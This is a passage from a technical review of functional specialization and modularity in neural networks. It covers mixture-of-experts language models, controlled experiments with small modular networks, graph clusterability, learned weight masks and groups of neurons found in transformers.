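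The specialized neurons were unevenly distributed. For each group of texts, 13% to 23% of the experts held 66% to 83% of the neurons that appeared only in that group's top set. The router tended to send a group's tokens to those experts, although the link weakened when Zhou and colleagues corrected for how often each expert ran. Their account explains how routing can vary by topic even though the individual experts are mixed.

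Differences between models cannot account for the disagreement, because four of these studies examined OLMoE or a later version of it:

| What the study measured | Result for OLMoE |
|---|---|
| Fit of short labels to passages where each expert has most effect (Herbst and colleagues) | F1 above 0.8 for most experts |
| Fit of labels from the same method to ordinary passages (Lasy and colleagues) | F1 of 0.31 on average |
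| Clusters of meaning among the 20 best predictors of each expert (Lasy and colleagues) | 10.8 on average |
| Routing weight taken by the same two or three experts in every field (Wang, Xu and colleagues) | 30% to 44% in three layers |
| Share of tokens going to the experts rich in a group's neurons, for that group minus other groups (Zhou and colleagues) | 13.5 percentage points |

These measures concern an expert's strongest effects, its full range of inputs, its total traffic and the neurons inside it. An expert can have its strongest effects on a narrow set of inputs, process varied inputs overall and still be somewhat more active on medical text. These properties are not enough for functional specialization, which also requires that other modules do not do the same work.

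Removing experts is a more direct test. Wang, Bhagia and Min trained a standard model with 128 experts per layer and, for each field of MMLU, kept only the experts most relevant to it. Accuracy fell by about ten percentage points with a quarter of the experts left and by about 15 with an eighth left, so even the ability to answer questions in one field depended on many experts.

### Changing the experts to make them interpretable

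Wang, Bhagia and Min changed the training so that groups of experts would specialize by topic. Their design, EMO, relies on the fact that a document usually has one topic. The router averages its shares over all the tokens in a document and selects the d experts with the highest averages. It must then choose each token's eight experts from this pool. No one labels the topics, and different documents can use different pools.

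The researchers varied d at random from document to document so that the model would work with groups of any size. They also balanced the load over many documents, because balancing it within a few would have spread those documents' tokens over all the experts and made training unstable.

EMO lost about one percentage point on the MMLU fields when it used only a quarter of its experts, and about three points when it used an eighth. The researchers also grouped tokens by how the model routed them and had a language model describe the groups. The standard model's groups were grammatical, such as prepositions or definite articles, while EMO's were topics such as health or US politics. The full EMO model scored 0.4 points higher than the standard one on MMLU but 0.8 to 1.9 points lower on the other four sets of benchmarks. This is a small loss in exchange for groups of experts that can work separately,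 though the results don't show that each expert has a single role.

Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, aimed instead to make individual neurons interpretable. Their design, MoE-X, uses ReLU, an activation function that sets negative values to zero, so most neurons in an expert output zero. It also sends each token to the experts likely to have the fewest active neurons. To avoid running every expert first, the router estimates the number of active neurons in each as D · Φ(m/s), where D is the number of neurons, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and m and s are the estimated mean and standard deviation of the neurons' inputs.

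The models in the table are small models trained to predict moves in written chess games, where the true board state is known. They all used the same number of active parameters. Coverage measures how well the best single neuron detects each property of the board, and reconstruction measures how well the neurons together recover the board.

| Model | Coverage | Reconstruction | Prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
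| Dense model in the style of GPT-2 | 0.356 | 0.608 | 0.213 |
| The same with ReLU | 0.312 | 0.581 | 0.215 |
| Standard mixture of experts | 0.424 | 0.734 | 0.212 |
| MoE-X | 0.428 | 0.840 | 0.211 |
| Monet, the better of two versions | 0.312 | 0.528 | 0.210 |

Almost all the gain in coverage came from replacing the dense model with a mixture of experts. ReLU accounted for most of the further gain in reconstruction, raising the score from 0.734 to 0.829 without the new router. But ReLU lowered both scores in the dense model, so inactive neurons do not always make a network easier to interpret.

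On ordinary text, Yang and colleagues had one language model describe 1,000 random neurons and another use the descriptions to predict which passages would activate them. The smaller MoE-X matched a small GPT-2 with a sparse autoencoder, and the larger one did better. On perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text, MoE-X did worse than a standard mixture of experts in five of eight comparisons and better in three. All of these interpretability scores apply to individual neurons, so an expert could contain 2,000 readable neurons with no common theme.

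Monet's low scores conflict with the results of Park and colleagues, who developed it and reported that using a very large number of tiny experts makes each one easier to interpret. Yang and colleagues attribute its poor performance to a shortcut for choosing among so many experts, which ties their selection scores together and prevents them from acting independently. But Yang and colleagues measured how well Monet's internal activity tracked a chess board, whereas Park and colleagues examined which concepts activated its experts in language. Monet's experts might respond to recognizable topics in text and still represent chess positions poorly.

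## Controlled tests of whether separate wiring gives separate functions

Nobody knows the best way to divide work among the experts in a language model, which is one reason studies of them reach different conclusions. Two studies of much smaller networks avoid this problem by using artificial tasks for which the best division is known. Béna and Goodman varied the number of connections between two modules. Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie compared modules that had to learn their own roles with modules that were assigned the correct ones.

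### Two modules that need to share one bit

Béna and Goodman's network receives images of two handwritten digits and has to identify both, in an order that depends on whether they have the same parity (both odd or both even). The network has two modules, and in the main experiment each receives only one of the digits. A module can recognize its own digit without help, and it needs only one bit from the other module, the parity of the other digit, to determine the correct order.

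Each module is a recurrent network, so its neurons receive the module's own previous activity as well as new input. It runs for two to five steps and has only 25 neurons, which leaves little spare capacity. The neurons within a module are densely connected, but modules are linked by only a fraction p of the possible connections between them, and the researchers chose p.

This choice determines Q, the measure of structural modularity. A module of n neurons has n² internal connections, and pn² connections run in each direction between the modules. The share of all connections that fall inside a module is therefore 1/(1 + p). Shuffling the connections at random would leave half of them inside, so

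Q = 1/(1 + p) − 1/2 = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p))

| p | Connections in each direction (25 neurons per module) | Q |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 625 | 0 |
| 0.1 | about 62 | 0.41 |
| 0.01 | about 6 | 0.49 |
| 0.0016 | 1 | 0.498 |

From the second row to the last, the number of connections falls from about 62 to one, but Q rises by less than 0.1, so Q hardly distinguishes a fairly wide channel from the narrowest one possible.

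### Probing, ablation and correlation

Béna and Goodman measured functional specialization in three ways, freezing the trained network each time:

- For probing, they trained a new network to name one of the digits from the output of a single module. A specialized module allows good guesses about one digit and poor guesses about the other.
- For ablation, they trained a new readout to name the digits from both modules together, then masked one module. A specialized module causes a large loss for one digit only.
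- For correlation, they kept one digit the same and changed the other. The activity of a specialized module stays similar as long as its own digit does not change.

They rescaled each score so that 0 means no link between a module and a digit and 1 means a perfect link. A module's specialization is its score for the first digit minus its score for the second, and the network's specialization is half the difference between its two modules:

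F = |F₀ − F₁| / 2

Suppose a probe of the first module identifies the first digit with 95% accuracy and the second with 55%. Chance is 10%, so the rescaled scores are 0.94 and 0.50, and F₀ is 0.44. If the second module is the mirror image, F₁ is −0.44 and the network scores 0.44. Even the ideal solution would score at most 0.89, because a module that contains only the parity of the other digit still lets a probe identify that digit correctly one time in five.

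The probing and ablation tests both use readouts trained afterwards, so they measure what information a module contains. A module may contain the other digit's identity without the network using it. Removing the module and checking which part of the original task fails would give stronger evidence of its function.

### How separate the modules had to be

On all three measures, specialization was weak even in networks with Q above 0.4, where at least 90% of the connections are inside a module, and rose sharply only as Q approached its maximum of 0.5. Béna and Goodman likewise concluded, in a preprint first posted in 2021, that structural modularity guarantees specialization only at extreme levels.

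The threshold looks less extreme given what the task requires. Each module needs one bit, and a single connection can carry more than that because its signal can take many values and the network runs for several steps, so sixty-two connections are far more than enough. The same Q can also correspond to very different numbers of connections between modules. At a Q of 0.49, modules of 25 neurons have about six connections in each direction, while modules of 100 neurons would have about 100. The outcome seems to depend on how much the modules can exchange relative to how much they need to, and Q measures neither.

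The training loss also does not penalize modules for sending each other information about their digits, so a module can send its whole digit if the connections have room for it. Accuracy rose with the number of connections, as one would expect from a network with more weights.

### Inputs, module size and correlated digits

Modules specialized much more when each received its own digit than when both received both digits. With separate digits, specialization depended mainly on the number of connections between the modules. When both modules saw both digits, it depended mainly on their size, and they specialized when they were too small for either one to recognize both digits alone.

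Specialization also depended on the inputs. Béna and Goodman varied how often the two digits were equal. When the digits usually matched, recognizing one gave a module a lot of information about the other, and specialization disappeared. Specialization was stronger when the modules received letters from two separate sets. What a module learned about one set was less useful for the other, and learning both would have taken more capacity.

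Two changes near the output had smaller effects. A layer of only five neurons before the final readout increased specialization, possibly because the modules then had to do most of the computation themselves. Giving each module its own readout, and using the more confident answer, reduced specialization. One module often ended up determining all the answers, so it needed information about both digits. Béna and Goodman acknowledge that determining the answer and providing context could count as separate functions, which their measures would not detect.

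### Specialization that changes from step to step

Béna and Goodman also measured specialization at each step while a network with separate inputs and a shared readout processed a pair of images. The weights were fixed by then, so any change in specialization came from the activity of the neurons.

When the images stayed the same throughout, specialization dropped as soon as the modules began to communicate over many connections, then leveled off. The researchers suggest that an unchanging image provides all its information at once, so further communication adds little. When they added fresh noise at every step, each new view of a digit provided additional information, and specialization kept falling in highly connected networks.

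In a third version, both images began as pure noise and each digit appeared at a random time. While only one digit was visible, both modules specialized in it. When the second appeared, each module shifted towards specializing in its own digit before specialization faded again. These changes were faster in networks with more connections.

A single measurement can therefore misrepresent what a module does, much as recording gpt-oss-20b's routing while it reads a question misses the differences that appear when it answers. But part of the change may come from how specialization is measured. A module that has received the other digit's identity scores as less specialized, even if it alone still recognizes its own digit.

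### Known rules and four kinds of model

In Béna and Goodman's main experiment, each module already receives its own digit as input. In *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022) gave all modules the same input and tested whether training would divide the work between them.

Their tasks consist of known rules. In the simplest version, the input is two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and a label c that states which rule applies. The answer is

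y = α_c x₁ + β_c x₂

where each rule has its own randomly chosen α and β. If the input is (1, 2), a rule with α = 2 and β = 1 gives 4, and a rule with α = −1 and β = 3 gives 5. Other versions used similar rules suited to attention layers and recurrent networks. There were always as many modules as rules, so the ideal arrangement is one module per rule.

The researchers compared four kinds of model with roughly equal numbers of parameters:

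| Model | How it assigns the work |
|---|---|
| Monolithic | One network handles every rule |
| Modular | Each module sets its own weight in the answer, using the numbers and the rule label |
| Modular-op | A router sets the weights, using only the rule label |
| GT-Modular ("ground truth") | The rule label selects the correct module directly |

The three modular types each compute a weighted sum of their modules' outputs. Mittal and colleagues prove that, with enough capacity, each type can compute everything the types below it in the table can. The Modular type could therefore reproduce the perfect arrangement, so if it does not, the cause is the training rather than a limit on what the network can represent.

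They trained about 20,000 models of several sizes on tasks with 2 to 32 rules, repeating each setting with different rules and starting weights. Every training step used new random data, so the models could not rely on memorizing examples.

### Measuring collapse and specialization

An activation matrix shows how much each module contributes to the answers for each rule. This one illustrates collapse:

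| | Module 1 | Module 2 | Module 3 | Module 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rule 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Rule 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Rule 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Module 3 does nothing, like a dead capsule, while module 4 handles two rules. To measure how little the least used module contributes, Mittal and colleagues calculate

C = 1 − R · min p(m)

where R is the number of rules and p(m) is the share of the total work that module m does. Here module 3 has a share of 0, so C is 1, its highest possible value. A second collapse measure covers the underuse of all the modules.

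Specialization needs its own measures. One of them uses mutual information, the amount that knowing the active module reveals about the rule:

S = 1 − I(module; rule) / log R

In the example, modules 1 and 2 each identify one rule, but module 4 leaves two possible rules. The mutual information is 1.5 bits out of a possible 2, so S is 0.25. Lower values are better on both measures.

| Arrangement of four modules | Collapse, C | Lack of specialization, S |
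|---|---|---|
| One module per rule | 0 | 0 |
| The matrix above | 1 | 0.25 |
| All modules contribute equally to every rule | 0 | 1 |

The last row shows why both measures are necessary. Perfectly equal use of the modules is compatible with no specialization at all.

Mittal and colleagues used two more measures of specialization. Alignment is the distance between the activation matrix and the nearest one-module-per-rule arrangement. Adaptation measures whether module use shifts to match the new rule frequencies when some rules become more common than others.

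### What training found

The models with the correct assignment did best in most comparisons and also learned faster. Their advantage was largest when there were many rules, and a monolithic network did about as well, sometimes better, when there were only a few.

The ordinary Modular type usually beat the monolithic one, but often by a small margin. Its modules specialized more than they would have with random activation, but they remained far from one module per rule. They also suffered from collapse, which random activation avoids. Both problems grew worse as the number of rules increased, which is when specialization would have helped most.

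The Modular-op type, whose router receives only the rule label and not the numbers, had better accuracy and less collapse than the Modular type, especially with many rules. Its specialization was only slightly better. Part of the difficulty is therefore that irrelevant information influences the choice of module, but some difficulty remains even when the numbers are hidden.

One likely reason is the loss function. All these models were trained with a loss that compares the correct answer with the blended output of their modules, an approach the 1991 mixture-of-experts paper rejected. Mittal and colleagues did not test load balancing or that paper's competitive loss, and they did not tune the training settings for each model. Their results show that a common way of training modules fails to make them specialize, but other methods might do better.

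The comparison also doesn't separate the benefit of specialization from any benefit of easier training. A model given the correct assignment uses exactly one module for each input and doesn't have to learn which one to use, which may explain some of its advantage over the Modular-op type.

In the simplest version, the modules are connected only through a shared encoder and decoder, yet they still mixed their functions. Together with Béna and Goodman's experiments, this suggests that cutting connections is not enough to separate functions when all the modules receive the same input. Something else has to favor a particular division, such as different inputs or modules too small to do everything.

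### How exact the division has to be

In *On The Specialization of Neural Modules*, Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2024) reached a stricter conclusion by mathematically analyzing linear networks, which are simple enough that the whole course of training can be calculated.

One of their tasks uses eight objects that differ in size, shape and color, with two possible values for each feature. The network also receives a unique label for each object. Some of the required outputs depend only on the three features, while others are unique to one object. A network that computes the first kind of output from the features alone can learn to do so from as few as three suitable examples, and four random examples are enough 91% of the time. A network that relies on the labels must be trained on all eight objects.

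Jarvis and colleagues prove that an undivided network always mixes the two kinds of information. Giving each kind of output its own module removes some of the mixing, but the feature module still uses the unique labels if its inputs include them. It specializes fully only when both its inputs and its outputs exclude everything specific to single objects. Jarvis and colleagues give the example of a module meant to detect red, which may learn to detect features of cars if many of the red things in its training images are Ferraris.

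They also trained convolutional networks on images of three digits side by side. The networks had to identify each digit and also classify the whole number, from 0 to 999, as one of 1,000 classes. In an undivided network, the second task interfered with the first. A network with a separate half for each task identified the individual digits in new images almost perfectly. Both halves received the whole image, so separating only the outputs was enough here. The mathematical condition may be stricter than necessary in practice, at least when the input doesn't contain a ready-made label for each combination.

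*Mixture of Experts Provably Detect and Learn the Latent Cluster Structure* (2025) gives a more encouraging theoretical result about training. It proves that, for simplified data with hidden clusters, gradient descent can lead experts to learn the tasks of particular clusters. The number of experts that learn a cluster can vary, whereas Mittal and colleagues allowed exactly one module per rule. With a spare expert, it would be less harmful for one module to fall out of use. But the proof applies to training with a separate phase for the output layer, so it doesn't show that ordinary training of a whole network would succeed.

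### Scarce connections in an undivided network

Results from a network with no fixed modules support Béna and Goodman's finding that limited resources encourage specialization. In *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) trained a network with three hidden layers to compute five functions of two numbers, including a + b, a² and a(a + b). They penalized the absolute size of the weights, which pushes unnecessary weights to zero.

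They then disabled the weights one at a time to see which functions each affected. Their specialization score is higher when the important weights matter to fewer functions. In the last hidden layer, the median score was 0.28 without the penalty and 0.88 with a strong one. The first hidden layer specialized much less, perhaps because all five functions need similar information about the inputs. A penalty on the squares of the weights, which shrinks them without removing them, had a weaker effect.

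When Shi and colleagues kept only the weights important to one function, the network still computed that function well but did worse on the others. This is good evidence that specialized parts exist, but they are scattered sets of weights that the researchers had to find after training. The experiment doesn't show that these parts would match boundaries a designer set before training.

Function can also separate without much separation in the wiring. *Emergence of functionally differentiated structures via mutual information minimization* describes a network trained to minimize the information shared by two groups of neurons. Across 20 runs, the network's Q averaged only 0.11, and about half the runs produced a clear modular structure.

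### Functions that cut across neurons

All these measures assign functions to particular neurons, weights or modules. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, argue that this can make separate functions look shared. Suppose one neuron's activity is s + t and another's is s − t, where s is needed for one task and t for a second. Disabling either neuron harms both tasks. But half the difference between the two activities is t, so removing that combination harms only the second task.

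To find such combinations, the researchers trained a transformation of the network's activity and then removed one part of the result at a time. They tested this method on recurrent networks that had learned 11 tasks, two of which have nothing in common. One requires the network to respond in the direction opposite to a signal, and the other requires it to indicate which of two signals is stronger. The table gives their index of double dissociation, which is higher when each removal impairs performance on one task but not the other.

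| Activation function | Removing neurons | Removing parts after a rotation | Removing parts after a general linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softplus | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Tanh | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.47 |

The tanh network's neurons show no separation before the transformation, but a clear separation appears after it. Saha and colleagues found similar patterns for content and style in image models, and for grammar and meaning in language models. Those results are weaker evidence about function because they show that each part groups similar inputs together, but do not show that removing a part harms one ability and spares another.

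This qualifies the negative results on specialization. Béna and Goodman note that they could have missed functions spread across both modules, because they tested only the two modules they had defined. But this gives less support to the hope that fixed modules make functions easier to find, since a boundary does not help anyone find a function spread across neurons on both sides of it.

### From small tasks to language models

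Some of the conditions that discouraged specialization in the small networks also apply to the experts in a language model. Experts in the same layer all receive the same vector, and the layer adds their outputs. Topics, vocabulary and style tend to be correlated in text, as the digits were. Similar conditions apply to CapsNet's primary capsules, which have overlapping patches and shared parents.

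Other conditions in language models favor specialization. A single expert is far too small to learn everything the model must learn, and in the small experiments correct specialization was most useful in tasks with many rules. Those experiments therefore don't predict how far the experts in a large model will specialize, but they do show that dividing a model into experts is not evidence that the experts specialize.

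Direct studies of large models have found some specialization. *Do Domain-specific Experts exist in MoE-based LLMs?* (Do, Le and Tran, 2026) reports evidence of experts for particular subject areas in ten models with 3.8 billion to 120 billion parameters. *MoE Lens* (2026) also reports some specialization, but found that the models it examined relied mainly on a few experts, while the others added little to the final prediction. This reliance on a few experts resembles collapse, although experts that add little on the three types of text tested may matter for others.

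Herbst and colleagues found that single neurons matched concepts more closely in models that run a smaller share of their experts for each token, which is consistent with the effect of limited resources. Mixtral, which runs a quarter of its experts, scored lower than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs about 6%. These models also differ in training and design, so the comparison cannot show that the share of active experts caused the difference.

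Specialization in large models also changes over time, though on a different scale from the steps Béna and Goodman measured. Zhou and colleagues compared successive saved versions of models from three families. During the main phase of training, the ranking of experts by importance was fairly stable, but the ranking of the neurons inside them kept changing. Median correlations between the neuron rankings of successive versions were 0.84 to 0.94 in this phase, and above 0.99 in the later phase that prepares a model for use. An expert's role can therefore seem settled while its neurons are still being reorganized.

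## Looking for modules in networks after training

Designers chose the boundaries of most of the modules discussed so far. The opposite approach is to train an ordinary network and then check whether it divides into parts.

### The network as a graph

In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) used only the weights to look for modules. They treated a network as a graph in which each neuron is a point and each nonzero weight is a line between two neurons in neighbouring layers. A line's strength is the absolute value of its weight, so a strongly negative weight counts as a strong connection. In a convolutional network, each point is a whole detector rather than a single neuron.

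Clusterability is how well such a graph divides into groups with strong internal and weak external connections. Filan and colleagues measure it with the normalized cut, or n-cut. For groups X₁ to Xₖ, it is

n-cut = Σᵢ W(Xᵢ, rest) / vol(Xᵢ)

W(Xᵢ, rest) is the total strength of the connections that leave group i. The volume, vol(Xᵢ), is the total connection strength of each neuron in the group, summed over all its neurons, so connections within the group count twice. A low n-cut means the network is clusterable.

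Suppose four neurons form a chain, A–B–C–D, with connections of strength 1, 0.2 and 1. The neurons' own totals are 1, 1.2, 1.2 and 1. Splitting the chain in the middle cuts only the weak connection, and each half has a volume of 2.2:

0.2 / 2.2 + 0.2 / 2.2 = 0.18

Grouping A with C and B with D cuts every connection:

2.2 / 2.2 + 2.2 / 2.2 = 2

Dividing the n-cut by the number of groups gives the average share of a group's connection strength that leaves the group. This average is 9% for the split in the middle and 100% for the alternating groups.

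A real network has far too many possible groupings to check one by one. Filan and colleagues therefore use spectral clustering, which finds a good grouping but not necessarily the best:

1. Put the connection strengths in a matrix A and the neurons' totals on the diagonal of a matrix D, then compute L = D⁻¹(D − A).
2. Find the k eigenvectors of L with the smallest eigenvalues, where k is the number of groups wanted. An eigenvector is a list of numbers, here one per neuron, that L only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor.
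3. Use each neuron's entries in these eigenvectors as its coordinates, and sort neurons with similar coordinates into the same group.

For the chain, the first eigenvector gives every neuron the same number, and the second is (1, 0.83, −0.83, −1). A and B have similar values in the second eigenvector, far from those of C and D, so the method splits the chain in the middle. The second eigenvalue is 0.17, slightly below the n-cut of that split. In general, small eigenvalues indicate that a graph is easy to divide.

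Spectral clustering returns k groups for any network, even one with random weights, so a network's n-cut has to be compared with a baseline. Filan and colleagues compared each trained network with untrained ones and with 50 copies of itself with the weights shuffled within each layer. Shuffling changes only the arrangement of the weights, so if the trained network has a lower n-cut than its shuffled copies, the arrangement must be responsible.

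### Which networks proved clusterable

Most of the experiments used fully connected networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons each, trained on MNIST or Fashion-MNIST. Filan and colleagues measured the networks before and after pruning, which removed 90% of the weights during extra training. They also trained some networks with dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons at each training step.

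Pruning and dropout both lowered the n-cut, and dropout also widened the gap between the networks and their shuffled copies. The main results use 12 groups, but a check with four groups clearly shows the size of these effects. Each row of the table covers ten pruned networks, each compared with 320 shuffled copies.

| Dataset | Dropout | N-cut, trained | N-cut, shuffled | Networks below all their shuffled copies |
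|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | no | 2.00 | 2.04 | 7 of 10 |
| MNIST | yes | 1.84 | 2.04 | 10 of 10 |
| Fashion-MNIST | no | 1.88 | 1.99 | 10 of 10 |
| Fashion-MNIST | yes | 1.73 | 2.01 | 10 of 10 |

The differences between trained networks and their shuffled copies are reliable but small. With four groups, 43% to 50% of a group's connection strength leaves the group, compared with about 50% after shuffling. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), an earlier version of the work, describes the trained networks as "rather monolithic" in absolute terms. When the researchers divided the networks into only two groups, none was significantly more clusterable than its shuffled copies.

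Pruning did not make small convolutional networks more clusterable than their shuffled copies. Larger ones trained on CIFAR-10 were more clusterable than their shuffled copies only when trained with both dropout and pruning. But six pretrained ImageNet classifiers, including VGG-16 and ResNet-50, were each more clusterable than at least 99 of 100 shuffled copies. Inception-V3 also had a low n-cut in absolute terms, which Filan and colleagues attribute to its modular architecture.

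The earlier version also tested whether gradient descent produces clusters regardless of what the network learns. When the images and labels were random and too numerous to memorize, pruned networks were no more clusterable than their shuffled copies. With 3,000 random images, the ten networks trained without dropout memorized the labels, and after pruning each had a lower n-cut than all of its shuffled copies. The clusters therefore seem to come from learning, but the task does not need meaningful parts, since memorizing noise is enough to produce them.

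Filan and colleagues also designed tasks with separate parts. In one, each image contained two small digits side by side, and the answer was the last digit of their sum. In the control task, both digits were the same and the answer was that digit. Networks trained on the sum differed more from their shuffled copies than the control networks did, as one would expect if different neurons handled the two halves of the image, but their absolute n-cuts were no lower.

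### Attempts to make networks more clusterable

Filan and colleagues added a penalty on the second, third and fourth eigenvalues to the training loss, because small eigenvalues indicate an easily divided graph. The calculation took a lot of computing, so they tried the penalty only on a small network with MNIST digits reduced to 7 × 7 pixels. The table gives averages over ten networks, with 12 groups.

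| Training | N-cut, trained | N-cut, shuffled | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.02 | 10.04 | 95.7% |
| Ordinary, then pruned | 7.11 | 7.43 | 93.4% |
| Penalty | 8.93 | 8.14 | 95.9% |
| Penalty, then pruned | 5.51 | 6.31 | 89.6% |

The penalty lowered the n-cut both with and without pruning. Without pruning, the shuffled copies were even more clusterable than the trained networks, so the penalty had changed the distribution of the weights more than their arrangement. With pruning, the arrangement did contribute to clusterability, but accuracy was almost four points lower than in ordinary pruned networks. Filan and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as small, which fits only the unpruned networks.

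Their other method changes only the starting weights. They randomly gave each hidden neuron one of ten tags, then multiplied the weights between neurons with different tags by 0.6 and those between neurons with the same tag by 4.6. These factors keep the average size of the weights the same. After training, fully connected networks were more clusterable with no loss of accuracy, but convolutional networks changed much less.

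### Whether the clusters have functions

A low n-cut describes wiring, so it leaves open whether a cluster does an identifiable part of the task. Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, call a network locally specialized if particular groups of neurons perform comprehensible sub-tasks. Since judging this directly would need a person to inspect every cluster, they measured two substitutes:

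- Importance is the drop in accuracy after removing the neurons of a cluster.
- Coherence is how closely the neurons in a cluster relate to the same feature or class. One test for it searches for a single image that excites the whole cluster.

Researchers grouped neurons into clusters, some based on the network's weights and others on correlations between the neurons' activities. They then divided each cluster by layer and compared each piece with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer.

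Unusually many clusters were highly important, but a typical cluster was often no more important than a random group of neurons. In the CIFAR-10 networks, clusters from every clustering method were less important on average than random groups. Coherence was more consistent for visual features. In two ImageNet classifiers, a single image could excite a typical weight-based cluster roughly 9% to 22% more strongly than a random group. Clusters based on correlated activity also did well on this test, which is less surprising because neurons that respond together are easy to excite together.

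The clusters did not correspond to classes. Removing a cluster usually harmed the classes more evenly than removing a random group did. Hod and colleagues recommend their method for finding groups worth investigating, since it does not identify what a group does.

Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, found that neurons may form clusters simply because they duplicate one another. They trained 249 small networks on MNIST and grouped neurons by functional similarity instead of by weights. Dropout strengthened the clusters more than any other method they tried, although they had expected it to weaken them by spreading functions over many neurons. It hardly changed the number of clusters, but it made the neurons in each cluster near-copies of one another, probably so that another neuron could take over when dropout switched one off.

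Lange and colleagues suggest that this may also explain why dropout made Filan and colleagues' networks more clusterable. It also complicates the coherence result, because Hod and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 networks with dropout, and a group of copies would respond strongly to one image without dividing any task into parts.

Lange and colleagues also compared definitions of similar function. Some group neurons that respond to inputs in similar ways, and others group neurons that affect the network's output or loss in similar ways. The two kinds of definition produced quite different clusters. Neurons that respond to the same strokes need not contribute to the same answers, so "the function of a cluster" can mean two things even within one layer. MNIST may be too simple to have a natural modular solution, as the researchers acknowledge, so the disagreement could be smaller on other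 tasks.

### Learned weight masks

Another way to search is to choose a function first and look for the weights that perform it. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, do this with a mask, a list that marks each weight as kept or removed. The procedure is as follows:

1. Train the network on the full task, then freeze its weights.
2. Give each weight a number lᵢ that determines its probability of staying, which starts at 0.9.
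3. Run the network on one part of the task, keeping or removing each weight at random according to its probability.
4. Adjust the numbers lᵢ to reduce the loss on that part plus a penalty, α Σ lᵢ, which favors removing weights.
5. At the end, keep the weights whose probability is above one half.

The weights left after masking form a subnetwork that can perform the chosen function. The masks apply to weights rather than neurons because two functions can use the same neuron through different weights.

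A modular network should use different weights for different functions and reuse the same weights when it needs one function twice. Csordás and colleagues looked for both properties. To test the first, they trained networks to add or multiply two-digit numbers, with an extra input specifying the operation. The masks for addition and multiplication overlapped most in the input and output layers and less in between, so the networks had partly separated the operations.

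To test reuse, the researchers gave networks four numbers, a, b, c and d, and asked for both a + b and c + d. The networks learned addition twice, although one adding module could have computed both sums. When the researchers removed the weights needed for the first sum, an ordinary feedforward network got 20% of the first sums right and 94% of the second. A recurrent network got 2% and 100%. Neuroscientists look for this kind of clean separation, but here the two parts perform the same operation on different inputs. Whether the networks shared weights depended more on where the numbers entered and left the network than on what the network had to do with them.

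Csordás and colleagues suggest that reuse is difficult because an ordinary network has no separate mechanism for moving data. To send c and d to the module that adds a and b, the network would have to learn weights that move the numbers without changing how it represents them. Designs such as neural module networks have this mechanism built in before training.

The researchers found a similar lack of reuse in networks that translate commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. The networks first learned all the commands. The researchers then trained a mask on commands in which "jump" appeared only by itself, but other verbs appeared in combinations. The remaining subnetwork did much worse on combinations with "jump", although the same rules govern all the verbs. The original networks must have relied on weights specific to those combinations.

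In image classifiers, the masks revealed weights that mattered mainly for one class. Removing the weights needed only for airplanes made the network misclassify airplanes as birds and ships, which also tend to appear against blue backgrounds. Weights can therefore specialize by class, even though Hod and colleagues' clusters of neurons did not. The networks and methods differ, but the contrast shows how much the result depends on whether researchers start from wiring or from function.

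### Groups of neurons in transformers

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers*, asked whether an ordinary transformer contains groups of neurons that resemble experts. Without changing the model, they sorted the feed-forward neurons in each layer of T5, a language model without experts, into 16 groups using correlations between neurons. For comparison, they examined Switch Transformer, a similar model trained with 16 real experts.

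They tested each neuron on 576 narrow functions of three kinds: telling apart two senses of a word, recognizing true facts, and classifying text for standard tasks. For each function, they selected the 1% of neurons in a layer whose activity best predicted the right answer. They counted a group as functional if it contained significantly more of these neurons than expected by chance. The table shows the share of functional groups.

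| Model and grouping | Word senses | Facts | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5, random groups | 25.2% | 6.1% | 0.7% |
| T5, groups found after training | 33.8% | 21.4% | 12.0% |
| Switch Transformer, random groups | 22.6% | 5.2% | 0.3% |
| Switch Transformer, its own experts | 35.4% | 26.0% | 21.9% |

The ordinary model also has concentrations of related neurons, though fewer of them relate to tasks than in the model with real experts. A quarter of the random groups, which served as a control, counted as functional for word senses. This is because neurons that predict one pair of senses often predict others, so any group that happens to contain several such neurons passes the test.

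When Zhang and colleagues added noise to the most task-related 10% of neuron groups in T5's last four layers, accuracy fell to chance. Above a certain amount of noise, disturbing whole groups did more damage than disturbing the same number of the most task-related individual neurons, so the neurons in a group seem to work together. But the noise also harmed tasks that hadn't been used to choose the groups, so although the experiment shows that the groups matter, it doesn't show that each has a separate function.

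In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) tested whether parts of a language model do separate jobs. They ran six models with 24 billion to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning, four domains that neuroscientists associate with different networks in the human brain. For each task, they wrote pairs of slightly different questions with different answers, estimated how much each neuron contributed to the difference, and kept the top 0.1% of neurons.

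Two tasks from the same domain shared 12.9% of these neurons on average, and two from different domains shared 3.0%. The researchers then replaced the activities of one task's neurons with their activities on the alternative question. Accuracy fell by 25.9% on other tasks in the same domain and by 2.5% on tasks in other domains. Disabling the language neurons caused grammatical errors but left reasoning largely intact. When the physical-reasoning neurons were disabled, the model reached wrong conclusions but still wrote well-formed sentences.

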